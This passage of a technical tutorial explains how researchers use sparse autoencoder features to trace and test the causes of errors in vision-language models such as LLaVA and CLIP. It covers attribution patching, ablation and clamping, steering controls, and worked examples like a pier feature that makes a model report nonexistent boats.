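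The grouping matters because a concept may be split over several features, so removing one may change nothing. For an underwater photograph, the heatmap had four groups that corresponded to four topics in the caption. When Lim and colleagues set one group to zero, that topic disappeared from the caption and the rest stayed. This is a single example, but it suggests that experiments can work better on groups than on individual features. A group can still miss some of a concept's features. For a picture of an elderly person with a walker, they needed a second round to remove the remaining features related to sitting.

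This method needs no labelled images and no guess about the cause. Its weakness is that it assumes attention shows which patches the model used. According to *See What You Are Told* (2025), some image tokens receive high attention even though they are unrelated to the word. These tokens have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the token that marks the beginning of a text, so the attention seems to come from a property of the tokens themselves. Features on those patches can rank higher for many words as a result, so a feature with a high raw score for every word of the answer is doubtful as a cause of the error.

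Averaging over all layers adds to the problem. Rajaram and colleagues' experiments suggested that LLaVA-NeXT-7B makes little use of its image tokens after about layer 12, yet attention in later layers counts just as much towards the average. The score also has no direction, so a feature that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that produced it. The filter could discard a very common feature, such as one for people, even if it influences many answers. Lim and colleagues designed the tool for someone examining one picture at a time, and they acknowledge that it doesn't scale directly to large automated studies.

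### Attribution

Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to the answer. It requires a precise definition of the answer and of what the model could have produced instead. Zhang and colleagues use the logits, which are the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. If the model chose token $v_c$ and the alternative is $v_b$, the logit difference is:

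$$d=u[v_c]-u[v_b]$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits. A positive $d$ means that the model scored its answer above the alternative. If a VLM wrongly answers "yes", the natural alternative is "no". The choice of alternative affects which features stand out. Comparing "wheelchair" with "walker" brings out the features that separate the two objects, while comparing it with "banana" brings out anything that suggests a person with limited mobility.

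The contribution of feature $j$ is the amount by which $d$ falls when the feature is set to zero:

$$R_j=d_{\text{before}}-d_{\text{after}}$$

Measuring this exactly takes one run of the model for each active feature on each token, which can mean more than 100,000 runs for one picture. The usual shortcut is to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which $d$ would change if each feature became slightly stronger. One forward and one backward pass through the model provide the gradients for all features at once. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's strength gives an estimate of its contribution:

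$$R_j\approx f_j\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial f_j}$$

Interpretability researchers call this attribution patching. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the same calculation for the text model GPT-2. Sorting 131,072 features by the result quickly revealed some for profanity and for sexual content involving children.

For the sparrow in the pond, the made-up model gives "bird" a strength of 2 and "water" a strength of 3. It scores "waterbird" at 2.85 and "landbird" at 1.3, so $d$ is 1.55. Strengthening "water" by 1 would raise the waterbird score by 0.7 and leave the landbird score unchanged, so its gradient is 0.7 and its contribution is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Strengthening "bird" by 1 would raise the waterbird score by 0.4 and the landbird score by 0.6, so its gradient is −0.2 and its contribution is 2 × −0.2 = −0.4. "Water" therefore caused the wrong answer, even though "bird"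 pushed the model toward the right one. The estimates are exact here because the toy model only adds and multiplies by constants, so setting "water" to zero reduces $d$ by exactly 2.1.

The sign is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues define a feature's influence as the value after the change minus the value before, which would give −2.1 for "water" and +0.4 for "bird". Sorting these values from highest to lowest would put "bird" at the top of the list of suspected features. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, subtract in the order given here, so a positive number means that the feature supported the answer.

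They applied it to CLIP, replacing the logit difference with the similarity between an image and a caption. To test the estimates, they set features to zero one at a time, largest estimated contribution first, and tracked how quickly the similarity fell. They also did the reverse, starting with no features and adding them back. On 5,000 images from 100 classes, ranking by attribution worked better in both tests than ranking by activation strength. The conditions were favourable because the features came from CLIP's last layer, which is followed only by a rescaling and a projection before the output. A feature in the middle of a VLM affects the answer through many more steps.

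Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined how much the choice between activation and attribution matters. In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features with a statistical score based on activations. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They selected this example after seeing their results, but their broader comparison gave a similar result. Across four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the score in 91 to 97% of cases where ablation had any effect, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear regression of the score on the feature's activation.

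The second range makes the regression look worse than guessing, partly because the regression used only the last word of the prompt and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The comparison with features selected by their difference in average activation is more relevant to the contrast between groups. In most combinations of model and task, sets selected by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets selected by that difference. All four models handled only text, and a larger effect doesn't make a feature the right explanation for an error. Still, the result is a good reason to check the attribution of any feature selected by a contrast.

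### When the gradient misleads

The gradient describes the effect of a small change, but setting a feature to zero can be a large change. Suppose the waterbird score in the toy model couldn't rise above 2. With "water" at 3, the score would be at this limit, and making "water" slightly stronger or weaker would have no effect. The gradient and the estimated contribution would both be zero. But setting "water" to zero would reduce the score to 0.75 and change the answer, so the list would be missing the feature responsible for the error.

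Something similar happens in real models when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of a token's attention already goes to one place. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important parts of a model. The other is that a part's large positive and negative effects can almost cancel in the estimate. The paper proposes recalculating the attention weights exactly to address the first problem, and switching off random parts of the backward pass to reduce the cancellation. One can also ablate random groups of low-scoring components to find out how much the search has missed.

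Guo and colleagues tested how accurate the estimate stays as the change grows. When they steered by an amount equal to the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for most features. Attribution therefore predicts the effect of removing a feature better than the effect of clamping it to an extreme value.

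*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a compromise between speed and accuracy. It ranks all attention heads by the gradient, computes a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and corrects only the flagged ones, using a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes. For SAE features, a simpler option is to narrow the list to a few dozen, then set each feature to zero and measure the effect directly. This corrects overestimated effects but can't recover features that the gradient ranking missed.

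### Features that contribute more than usual

Attribution explains one output at a time, and the features with the largest contributions may be perfectly legitimate. Dreyer and colleagues looked for contributions that were unusual for the class. For each ImageNet class, they calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each feature's contribution over training images of that class. They then took images that did not belong to the class but that CLIP matched to it with high confidence, and computed:

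$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In a hypothetical example, if a feature usually contributes 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 1.4 to a suspicious image, then $z$ is 4.5. Dreyer and colleagues examined features with $z$ above 3 by hand and found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: words with two meanings (a crane can be a bird or a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious correlations.

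They also propose looking for features that contribute a lot but whose top images don't match any expected label. The main advantage of both searches over the contrast between groups is that they don't require a suspicion about the cause. The first search does require reference images with reliable labels. If most training images of a class contain the same misleading background, the background feature will have a high average contribution and won't stand out.

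### Comparison before and after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a narrower task. If an error appears only afterwards, the features that changed are natural suspects. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, compared LLaVA with versions that they had fine-tuned on descriptions of places, colours or sentiments. They didn't use an SAE. Their procedure was as follows:

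1. They chose a word, such as "bus", collected images with that word in the caption, and recorded one activation vector per image from the same layer of both models.
2. They sorted each model's vectors into 20 clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. The centre of each cluster served as a concept.
3. They described each concept by the images closest to it and by the words that the language model's output layer associated with it.
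4. They matched each original concept with the most similar one in the fine-tuned model, as measured by cosine similarity, and calculated what percentage of their words the two had in common.

A high percentage means that fine-tuning only refined the concept, while a low one means that the concept more or less disappeared or that a new one replaced it. After the training on places, concepts for "bus" included more words such as "district" and "crossing". Khayatan and colleagues expected this change and treated it as a check that the method worked. This result doesn't show that the method would find an unintended change.

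They also calculated the direction in which each concept moved. If $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the activations for image $m$ before and after fine-tuning, and $A_k$ is the set of images that belong to concept $k$, the shift vector is the average change:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)$$

Adding this vector to the original concept usually brought it closer to its fine-tuned counterpart. This worked better when the individual images had moved in similar directions (correlation 0.65 in the colour experiment). A consistent shift helps with debugging because a researcher can add it to the original model and see whether the new error appears there too.

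K-means can produce somewhat different clusters from the same data, depending on where it starts, so some concepts could seem to change when the model hasn't. Clustering the original model's representations twice, from different starting points, would show how much change to expect from the algorithm alone.

SAEs make it possible to compare models feature by feature. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) took SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-MORE, a VLM built from it, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Each feature keeps its number, so one can measure how far its direction has moved. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), typically about 5% of the features had adapted to the multimodal model. That would still be around 1,600 features in an SAE with 32,768, so a second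 method has to narrow the list.

This comparison assumes that training altered individual features and left the rest of the space in place. If training rotated the whole space, nearly every feature would seem to have moved. An alternative is the crosscoder, a single SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models from one shared list of features. This avoids having to match features between the models, but *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* argues that a shared list can average away small changes in a feature's direction.

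A comparison also can't reveal anything that both versions share. In LLaVA, that includes any stereotype in the vision encoder, because standard training leaves the encoder unchanged.

### Choosing a method

When a repeated error has a plausible cause, such as a background or a written word, a good start is to compare features between groups of images that differ in that cause and as little else as possible. Averaging attribution over the failures then shows which of the selected features push the model towards the wrong answer. If no one suspects a particular cause, it makes more sense to look for features with unusually large contributions. If the error first appeared after fine-tuning, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can shorten the list of features before either approach is used.

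Attribution is the right method for a single error if the answer has an obvious alternative. If the SAE is in the language model, attribution should cover the question's tokens as well as the image's, since the wording may have caused the mistake. When a long description has no single alternative, the attention heatmap is more practical because it shows which features go with which phrase. The result explains only that one answer until the same features turn up in other failures.

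A suspected social bias is harder to trace, because the contrast will find features for the social group whether or not they affect the model's judgement. A model has to represent a person's apparent gender to describe a picture correctly. The bias question is whether that feature also contributes to an unrelated answer, such as "nurse" over "doctor". The best material is a large set of picture pairs that differ in apparent gender but show the same clothes, pose and surroundings. The contrast identifies the gender features, and attribution on the difference between the two job titles estimates how much they contribute. The individual values matter as well as the average, because a feature that pushes the answer towards "nurse" for women and "doctor" for men could average out to zero.

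## Testing whether a feature causes the error

Comparing groups of images or estimating attributions produces a short list of suspected features. To test one of them, a researcher keeps the image and the question the same, changes the feature's strength inside the model, and checks whether the error disappears. It is just as useful to strengthen the feature on an image that the model gets right and check whether the same error appears.

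### Forms of intervention

All the common interventions move the activation $x$ along the feature's direction $d_j$. They differ in how far they move it and on which tokens. Ablation removes the feature's whole contribution:

$$x'=x-f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Ablating a feature tests whether the model needs it to make the error. In the toy model, ablating the "water" feature changed the answer for the sparrow in the pond from "waterbird" to "landbird".

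Zero can be an unusual value, though. If a feature for daylight has a strength near 1 on almost every photograph, setting it to zero puts the model in a state it rarely encounters, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Mean-ablation sets the feature to its average strength $\bar f_j$ instead:

$$x'=x+(\bar f_j-f_j(x))\,d_j$$

Guo and colleagues used both forms on text models. Mean-ablation tests whether the error depends on the feature being stronger than usual on this input. If "water" averages 0.5 over all bird photographs, setting it to that average lowers the waterbird score for the sparrow in the pond from 2.85 to 1.1. That is below the landbird score of 1.3, so the error depends on the "water" feature being unusually strong.

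Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value $c$, whatever the input:

$$x'=x+(c-f_j(x))\,d_j$$

Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature. Setting $c$ high on a picture that doesn't contain the concept tests whether the feature can produce the error. For example, Rajaram and colleagues activated a water feature on all the image tokens of a picture of a cannon on dry land, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B then described a moat filled with water.

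A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If the water and a duck-like bill are each enough to make the model answer "waterbird", ablating the feature for only one of them won't change the answer. Conversely, a feature that produces an error when steered at high strength may play no part in the errors the model makes without steering.

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the direction, which changes every token by the same amount:

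$$x'=x+\alpha\,d_j$$

It is well suited to measuring how sensitive the output is. Guo and colleagues take a small step $\varepsilon$ in each direction and calculate the slope of the output score $F$:

$$T=\frac{F(x+\varepsilon d_j)-F(x-\varepsilon d_j)}{2\varepsilon}$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the standard deviation of the feature's strength, so that the model stays close to its normal state.

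Subtracting a large amount from a feature's strength can make it negative, which never happens in an SAE that uses ReLU. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) avoids this by applying ReLU after changing the feature strengths, which turns negative values into zero. Subtracting 3 from a feature with a strength of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 0.5. Suppression can at most ablate the feature, and the size of the change depends on how strong the feature was for that input.

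Conditional interventions act only where the feature is already active. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, tried several of them on PaliGemma 2. The version that works token by token changes token $p$ only if the feature's strength there exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$x'_p=\begin{cases}x_p+\alpha\,d_j & \text{if } f_j(x_p)>\theta\\ x_p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The per-input version changes every token in an input if any one of them is above the threshold. Conditional clamping applies the same check before clamping.

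| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Does the model need the feature to make this error? |
| Mean-ablation | Does it matter that the feature is stronger than usual here? |
| Clamping to a high value | Can the feature produce the error where the model was right? |
| Adding a multiple | How sensitive is the answer to the feature? |
| Conditional, per token | Does the effect come from the places where the model detects the concept? |
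| Conditional, per input | Can a correction leave pictures without the concept alone? |

Researchers don't always use these names the same way. Sasse and colleagues use "clamping" to mean scaling the direction by the sum of the feature's current strength and a chosen coefficient, so the result still varies with the input. The formulas are worth checking before comparing two studies.

### The reconstruction baseline

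Researchers often run the activation through the SAE, edit the feature strengths, and pass the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer. Zhang and colleagues define steering this way. Using the reconstruction also removes the error term $\varepsilon(x)$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture.

The toy model shows how this can produce a false result. Suppose the sparrow stands next to a larger puddle, so that "bird" has a strength of 2 and "water" a strength of 0.7. With the error term of (0.1, 0, −0.1), the landbird score is 1.3 and the waterbird score is 1.24, so the model is right. Without the error term, the scores are 1.2 and 1.29, and the answer changes to "waterbird". Now suppose someone leaves out the error term and sets a feature for snow to zero. The picture contains no snow, so the feature was already at zero and the edit does nothing. The answer still changes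 because the error term is missing, but the snow feature seems responsible.

One solution is to compare the steered reconstruction with the unsteered reconstruction, since both lack the error term. The other is to add the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this for the text model Gemma 2. If $f$ is the original list of strengths, $f'$ the edited list, and $\hat x(\cdot)$ the SAE's decoder, the new activation is:

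$$x'=\hat x(f')+\big(x-\hat x(f)\big)$$

When only feature $j$ has changed, the bias and all the other features cancel out, which leaves:

$$x'=x+(f'_j-f_j)\,d_j$$

This is the same as editing the activation directly, so the fair comparison is with the unmodified model.

Adding the error back also has a drawback, because the error term may contain part of the concept, and ablation doesn't remove that part. Joseph and colleagues' TopK SAEs with 64 active features captured 68% to 83% of the variation in CLIP's activations, depending on the layer. If ablating "water" with such an SAE has only a small effect, the model may still be getting information about water from the error term.

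Comparing two reconstructions avoids this problem, but only makes sense if the model still works on reconstructions. Researchers often report how well it works as the percentage of the loss that the SAE recovers, where 0% corresponds to setting the activations to zero and 100% to the intact model. This percentage can be misleading. One of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs, for part of an early layer of CLIP, recovered 91% of the loss, but the loss still rose from 3.41 to 4.52, which corresponds to giving the right answer about a third of its previous probability. The percentage was high because setting these activations to zero raised the loss to 16.3. It is safer to measure the unsteered reconstruction's accuracy on the questions that the experiment will use.

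### Replacement in TopK SAEs

TopK SAEs have a problem of their own. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the edit comes before the step that keeps the 256 strongest features:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(x-b_1)+b_2\big),\qquad z_j=c,\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{TopK}(z),\qquad \hat x=W_2\hat z+b_3$$

Here $z$ is the list of strengths and $c$ is the chosen value. If $c$ is zero, the experiment removes the feature from the top 256 and adds the one ranked 257th.

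Suppose the toy model's SAE keeps only the two strongest features per token, and the sparrow in the pond activates "water" at 3, "bird" at 2 and "reeds" at 1.5. The reconstruction then contains only "water" and "bird". Setting "water" to zero should lower the waterbird score to 0.8, below the landbird score of 1.2 (these figures include no error term). But "reeds" is now the second-strongest feature, so the SAE keeps it. If its direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6), it adds 1.05 to the waterbird score, raising it to 1.85. The model still answers "waterbird", and the researcher wrongly concludes that the "water" feature did not contribute to the error.

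With 256 places, the replacement is usually a weak feature, so the distortion should be smaller than in this example. It grows when a whole group of features is ablated, because a new feature replaces each one removed. Clamping a feature to a high value can instead push out the weakest of the 256, while clamping it to a low value may do nothing if the feature isn't selected. The remedy is to select the top features first, edit them, and skip the second selection.

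Even without replacement, a concept can remain after one feature is ablated if it is split over several, so Lim and colleagues ablated groups of features. If ablating one feature has no effect, the next step is to ablate it together with the features that are active in the same places.

### Strength and tokens

Zhang and colleagues clamped features to 50, Joseph and colleagues went up to 150, and Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575, but the meaning of each number depends on the scale of the SAE and layer. It is better to measure steering strength relative to the feature's own range. If "water" never exceeds 4 on real photographs, clamping it to 4 imitates a picture full of water, while clamping it to 40 creates a state that no picture would produce.

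Features also need different steering strengths, so Jørgensen and Hansen chose one for each feature. The benchmark they used had previously applied a single strength to all features. They generated 20 responses at each of 20 strengths, selected the best strength on some of the responses and reported its score on the others. They wanted the strongest steering that still gave fluent, relevant text, and they describe the technique as controlled damage to the model. The aim of debugging is to explain what the model does on ordinary pictures, so strengths within the normal range are more informative than the most effective one.

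Steering too strongly makes the model break down. To measure this, Rajaram and colleagues added a direction to LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image tokens at varying strengths and had another language model rate how far each answer moved towards the target object and how coherent it was. They plotted the two ratings together, so a direction did well only if it moved the answer without ruining the text. Both ratings correlated strongly with people's judgements. At workable strengths, the answers still reflected the original picture. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The workable range has to be measured for each model, as Anthropic did for its language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

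Someone who looks only at how strongly a feature responds after steering might mistake a collapsed picture for a removed concept. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares ways of steering image patches at strengths from negative to positive, turns the altered activations back into pictures, and records the response of a target feature. When steering used the patch activations directly, strong settings caused severe colour shifts, and the target response dropped quickly because the reconstructed picture had collapsed. Steering along a combination of SAE features gave a much smoother progression. These are visual comparisons of examples, not measurements over a large set.

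For this reason, a dose-response curve, which shows the output at a series of strengths, says more than any single setting. For the sparrow in the pond, it looks like this:

| Strength of "water" | Landbird score | Waterbird score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.75 | landbird |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.10 | landbird |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.45 | waterbird |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.15 | waterbird |
| 3 (actual) | 1.3 | 2.85 | waterbird |
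| 4 | 1.3 | 3.55 | waterbird |

The waterbird score rises steadily, and the answer changes at a strength of about 0.8. We can therefore predict that the unmodified model should classify the sparrow correctly beside a small puddle and incorrectly beside a large one, which we couldn't predict from a single ablation. If the curve were flat throughout the normal range and jumped only far above it, that would suggest that the feature can affect the output but didn't cause the error. A real curve may also level off or change direction, which a test at one strength would miss. The scores are more informative than the answers because the answer changes only once in the table, while the score changes at every step.

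The result also depends on which tokens are steered. Zhang and colleagues steered every token, including those of the question, which makes an effect more likely but harder to interpret. If a boat feature is strengthened on the text tokens, the model may write "boat" because the word has become more likely, without any change in how it processes the picture. A better test of a visual cause is to steer only the image tokens, ideally the patches where the feature is active, and then make the same change on other patches for comparison. The layer has to be early enough that the image tokens still affect the answer, which in LLaVA-NeXT-7B seemed to mean before about layer 12.

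The first token of a text often has extreme values and attracts a lot of attention, so editing it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. Guo and colleagues leave it unchanged, while Jørgensen and Hansen steer it along with the other tokens.

### The steerability score

Before testing a feature on an error, it helps to know whether the feature can affect the output at all. For their test of 12,000 CLIP features, Joseph and colleagues used a score called steerability. It compares the probabilities of the 5,000 vocabulary words before and after clamping a feature to a strength $s$ on all patches. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability afterwards, the score is:

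$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

$I$ is the set of images. The printed formula leaves out the sum over words, but the paper's explanation of the score requires it. Squaring the changes makes the score higher when the effect is concentrated on fewer words. If the probability was spread thinly before and steering divides it equally among $n$ words, each word gains about $1/n$ and the score is about $1/n$. The score is therefore about 1 for a feature that moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 for a feature that divides it among ten.

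Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10 at a strength of 150. They chose that strength because higher values caused no further change. In CLIP's last layer, 1,322 features passed, or 11% of the sample. Across the deeper layers, the share was between 10% and 15%. A "dragon" feature moved all the probability to the word "dragon", while an "apache" feature spread it over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

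Features gave access to about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with about 1% for neurons, more because there were many of them than because each one was better. Both figures come from a quarter of the layer, which is 12,000 features but only 192 neurons, so the average neuron gave access to more words than the average feature. Joseph and colleagues also report that the share of steerable units was similar for both. The wider coverage is still useful for debugging because it lets a researcher test many more suspected concepts.

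The score ignores meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same as one that equally promotes two words for the same thing. It also treats a loss of probability like a gain. If CLIP gave "cat" all the probability for a picture and steering spread it evenly over all 5,000 words, the score would be close to 1 even though the feature promoted no particular word. Because 150 is a saturating strength, a high score shows what a feature can do when steered that hard, but doesn't measure its effect on an ordinary picture.

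A low score doesn't rule out a feature as a cause of the error either. Steering one feature never consistently favored a single word, which Joseph and colleagues attribute to a gap in the vocabulary, yet the words it promoted most included "sand", "desert" and "beach". Rajaram and colleagues needed about 20 SAE features together to reproduce most of the effect of a direction that changed one object into another.

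In VLMs, too, most single features seem to have little visible effect. Only 11 of Zhang and colleagues' 100 object features changed the description of a white image. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered output to the feature at 6.36 out of 10 for selected examples, compared with 2.02 for a random selection. Sometimes a feature's label fitted the images but didn't predict the text. A feature that responded to pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman, and one for keys produced a story about developing analytics software.

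### Controls

Almost any strong intervention changes some answers, and some of the changes will be corrections. Zhang and colleagues clamped an irrelevant feature to a high value while LLaVA-NeXT-8B answered 100 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Nine answers improved and two got worse. A researcher who had a good reason to pick that feature and ran no comparison might have taken the nine corrections as proof that the feature caused the errors.

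The comparison should therefore include random features, changed by the same amount on the same tokens. For ablation, the random features should also be about as active on the test images as the suspected feature. Most features are inactive on any given patch, so ablating one picked completely at random usually does nothing, which makes the comparison too easy to pass. In Joseph and colleagues' test with birds and backgrounds, random ablation changed overall accuracy by less than 0.25 percentage points in nearly every case, but with one SAE it reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 64.2%.

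For this reason, a single random feature is not enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), a study of a text model, repeats the random selection 32 times and shows the whole range of results. If the suspected feature has a larger effect than all 32 random selections, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 33, or about 3%, provided nobody picked the feature for its effect on the same images.

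If the feature causes the error, weakening it should make the error less common and strengthening it should make the error more common. If both changes make the error less common, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance rather than to the concept the feature represents.

Another safeguard is to test on images that were not used to choose the feature, the strength or the form of intervention. Sasse and colleagues tried 12 features with five interventions at a range of strengths, and report the best combination for each model and dataset. The dataset had no separate test set, so they used all of it. With so many combinations, some would look good by luck. Running the benchmark without its images is also useful, since a question that the model can answer from the text alone can't test a visual cause.

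The wording of the question can affect the answer as much as the picture does. A feature may only make the model more inclined to say "yes", which looks like a hallucination when the right answer is "no". Asking the opposite question, so that the right answer is "yes", distinguishes this bias from a hallucination. Rajaram and colleagues tested their directions on a varied set of questions for each picture, which also reduces the risk that an effect depends on one phrase.

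Finally, the researcher should run unrelated tasks with the intervention in place. If ablating a feature for water reduces mistakes about birds but also makes the model worse at counting people, the ablation may have damaged the model generally. The feature could still be a cause of the original error, but the reduction in mistakes is weaker evidence that it is.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A VLM often reports a boat in harbour photographs that contain none. Attribution on a first set of photographs points to a vision encoder feature labelled "pier", with a typical strength of 2. The researcher collects 200 new photographs of harbours without boats and asks, "Is there a boat in the picture?" The unmodified model wrongly answers "yes" for 80 of them (40%).

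The researcher changes the feature only on the image patches and adds the SAE's error back, so the unmodified model is the right baseline. The tests give these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harbours without boats, "pier" set to zero: wrong "yes" | 40% | 14% |
| Same photographs, 32 matched random features set to zero one at a time: wrong "yes" | 40% | 37% to 42% |
| Beaches without piers or boats, "pier" clamped to 2: wrong "yes" | 5% | 31% |
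| Harbours with boats, "pier" set to zero: correct "yes" | 95% | 93% |
| Harbours without boats, "Is the water free of boats?", "pier" set to zero: wrong "no" | 38% | 15% |
| Counting people, "pier" set to zero: correct | 71% | 70% |

Ablating "pier" lowers the error rate on the harbour photographs from 40% to 14%, a far larger drop than ablating any of the random features produces. The model still recognises real boats, so ablation didn't just make it say "no". Ablation helps nearly as much when the question is reversed, which rules out a general preference for "yes" as the cause. The feature can also produce the error on the beach photographs, where the model rarely makes it. On the harbour photographs, clamping "pier" to 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives wrong answers in 14%, 25%, 41% and 53% of cases, a steady rise within the feature's normal range.

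The remaining 14% may have another cause, or the SAE may have missed part of the concept. If correct answers for the harbours with boats had fallen from 95% to 60%, the feature would probably carry information about boats themselves, and removing it would make the model miss real ones.

The tests also don't show that "pier" is the right name for the feature. It might respond to mooring posts, which most piers have. Photographs of piers without posts, and of posts without piers, would show which of them activates the feature. The researcher can then check the diagnosis without steering. If piers are the cause, the unmodified model should report boats more often on empty lakes with a pier than on empty lakes without one.

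## Diagnosing wrong answers and invented objects

In the invented harbour example, the model treated a pier as evidence of a boat. The same wrong answer could have had other causes. Suppose a VLM looks at a photograph of a blue banana on a yellow cloth and answers that the banana is yellow. There are four likely explanations, and each one predicts something different:

| Possible cause | What the features would show | Test |
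|---|---|---|
| The vision encoder missed the colour | No blue feature is active on the banana, although the SAE has one that works for other blue objects | A clearer photograph of the same banana should correct the answer |
| The encoder registered the colour, but the language model didn't use it | A blue feature is active on the banana | Setting that feature to zero should hardly change the scores for "yellow" and "blue" |
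| A misleading cue outweighed the colour | A yellow feature is active because of the cloth | Ablating that feature, or replacing the cloth, should correct the answer |
| Prior knowledge overrode the picture | A blue feature is active, and ablating it makes "yellow" even more likely | The model should also answer "yellow" without the picture |

The causes can combine, since prior knowledge overrides a faint colour more easily than a vivid one. They also need different remedies. A better vision encoder would help with the first cause but might not help with the last.

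### A glove, a walker and a duck

Lim and colleagues used VisualScratchpad to examine three pictures with LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Two came from MMVP, a dataset of questions about visible differences between paired pictures that CLIP represents as very similar. The features suggested that the encoder had captured the relevant detail in at least one of the two pictures, even though MMVP targets CLIP's blind spots.

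The first picture shows a cup on a gloved hand. Lim and colleagues asked the model whether the cup was on a surface or on a hand, and it chose the surface. Yet its attention was on the hand, and features for knitted gloves were active. They suspected that the model had failed to connect the glove with the word "hand". To test this, they changed the second option to "a hand with a mitten", without changing any features. The model then answered correctly.

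This fits their explanation, but the new question describes one option in more detail than the other, which might favour that option whatever the picture shows. Asking the same question about a cup on a table would reveal this bias. Lim and colleagues also read the features at layer 18, four layers before the one that supplies LLaVA's image tokens, so the information about the glove could have been lost later in the encoder. A direct steering test would keep the original question and strengthen a feature for hands on the patches that show the glove.

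In the second picture, an elderly person stands with a walker, but the model answered that the person was sitting. It attended to the walker, but the active features included ones for chairs, wheelchairs and sitting. This time Lim and colleagues steered the model by setting those features to zero, and the answer changed to "standing". This is good evidence that the model relied on a misleading cue. However, the question offered only two options, and removing features related to sitting would probably make "sitting" a less likely answer for any picture. The diagnosis would be more convincing if, after the same ablation, the model still recognised people who really were sitting.

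The third picture is the well-known drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although rabbit features were active too. When Lim and colleagues ablated the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. "Duck" was a correct answer, so there was no error to explain. The case is interesting because the encoder represented both readings before any steering. The changed answer adds little, since strengthening rabbit features might produce a rabbit in a picture that contains none, much as the pencil feature put pencils into a love poem.

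### The map without Bolivia

Zhang and colleagues investigated a mistake that LLaVA-NeXT-8B made on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to make VLMs hallucinate. Given a map that did not show Bolivia and a question about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin, the model answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". They attributed the mistake to the model's prior knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to "yes" rather than "no", first on the image tokens and then on the words of the question. In the image, the ten features with the highest attribution were mostly active on the legend, the country names and other labels, which they took to mean that the model was using the relevant parts of the image. In the question, the word "Bolivia" contributed most to the wrong answer, and "Amazon Basin", "to" and "the" also contributed. They concluded that the model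 could read the map but that the question had led it to answer from what it learned in training.

They then tried to shift the model's focus from the question to the writing on the map, using two features that respond to writing in photographs. Feature 257 responds to "Barcelona" on street signs, and feature 281 responds to "Los" on traffic signs. When they clamped feature 257 to a high value, the model replied that Bolivia was "not shown in its entirety" and that it couldn't tell whether the map covered the whole country. When they clamped feature 281, it replied that the map didn't specifically indicate whether Bolivia covered part of the Amazon Basin. It then added, "However, it is known that Bolivia is located", and went back to general knowledge.

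Neither reply fully corrects the mistake. The first implies that part of Bolivia is on the map, and the second again draws on the source of information that Zhang and colleagues were trying to suppress. Both are more cautious than a plain "yes", but almost any disturbance to the model could have produced that caution. In the same researchers' tests, clamping an irrelevant feature also corrected some hallucinations. Two successes on a single image are therefore weak evidence, especially if the researchers tried other features before choosing these.

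The "Barcelona" and "Los" features are an odd choice because neither appears related to this map, and the experiment doesn't show that clamping them made the model read the labels more carefully. Both come from Spanish-language place names, so they might affect answers about a map of South America in some other way. The change may also have come through the text, since the steering seems to have included the question's tokens and happened at layer 25, where image tokens may no longer have much influence.

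The attribution doesn't establish the explanation either. If features on the map's labels contributed to "yes", the image was part of the cause. The model may have misread a label or treated any map of the region as confirmation. The reversed sign in the paper's formula also leaves some doubt about which features favoured "yes".

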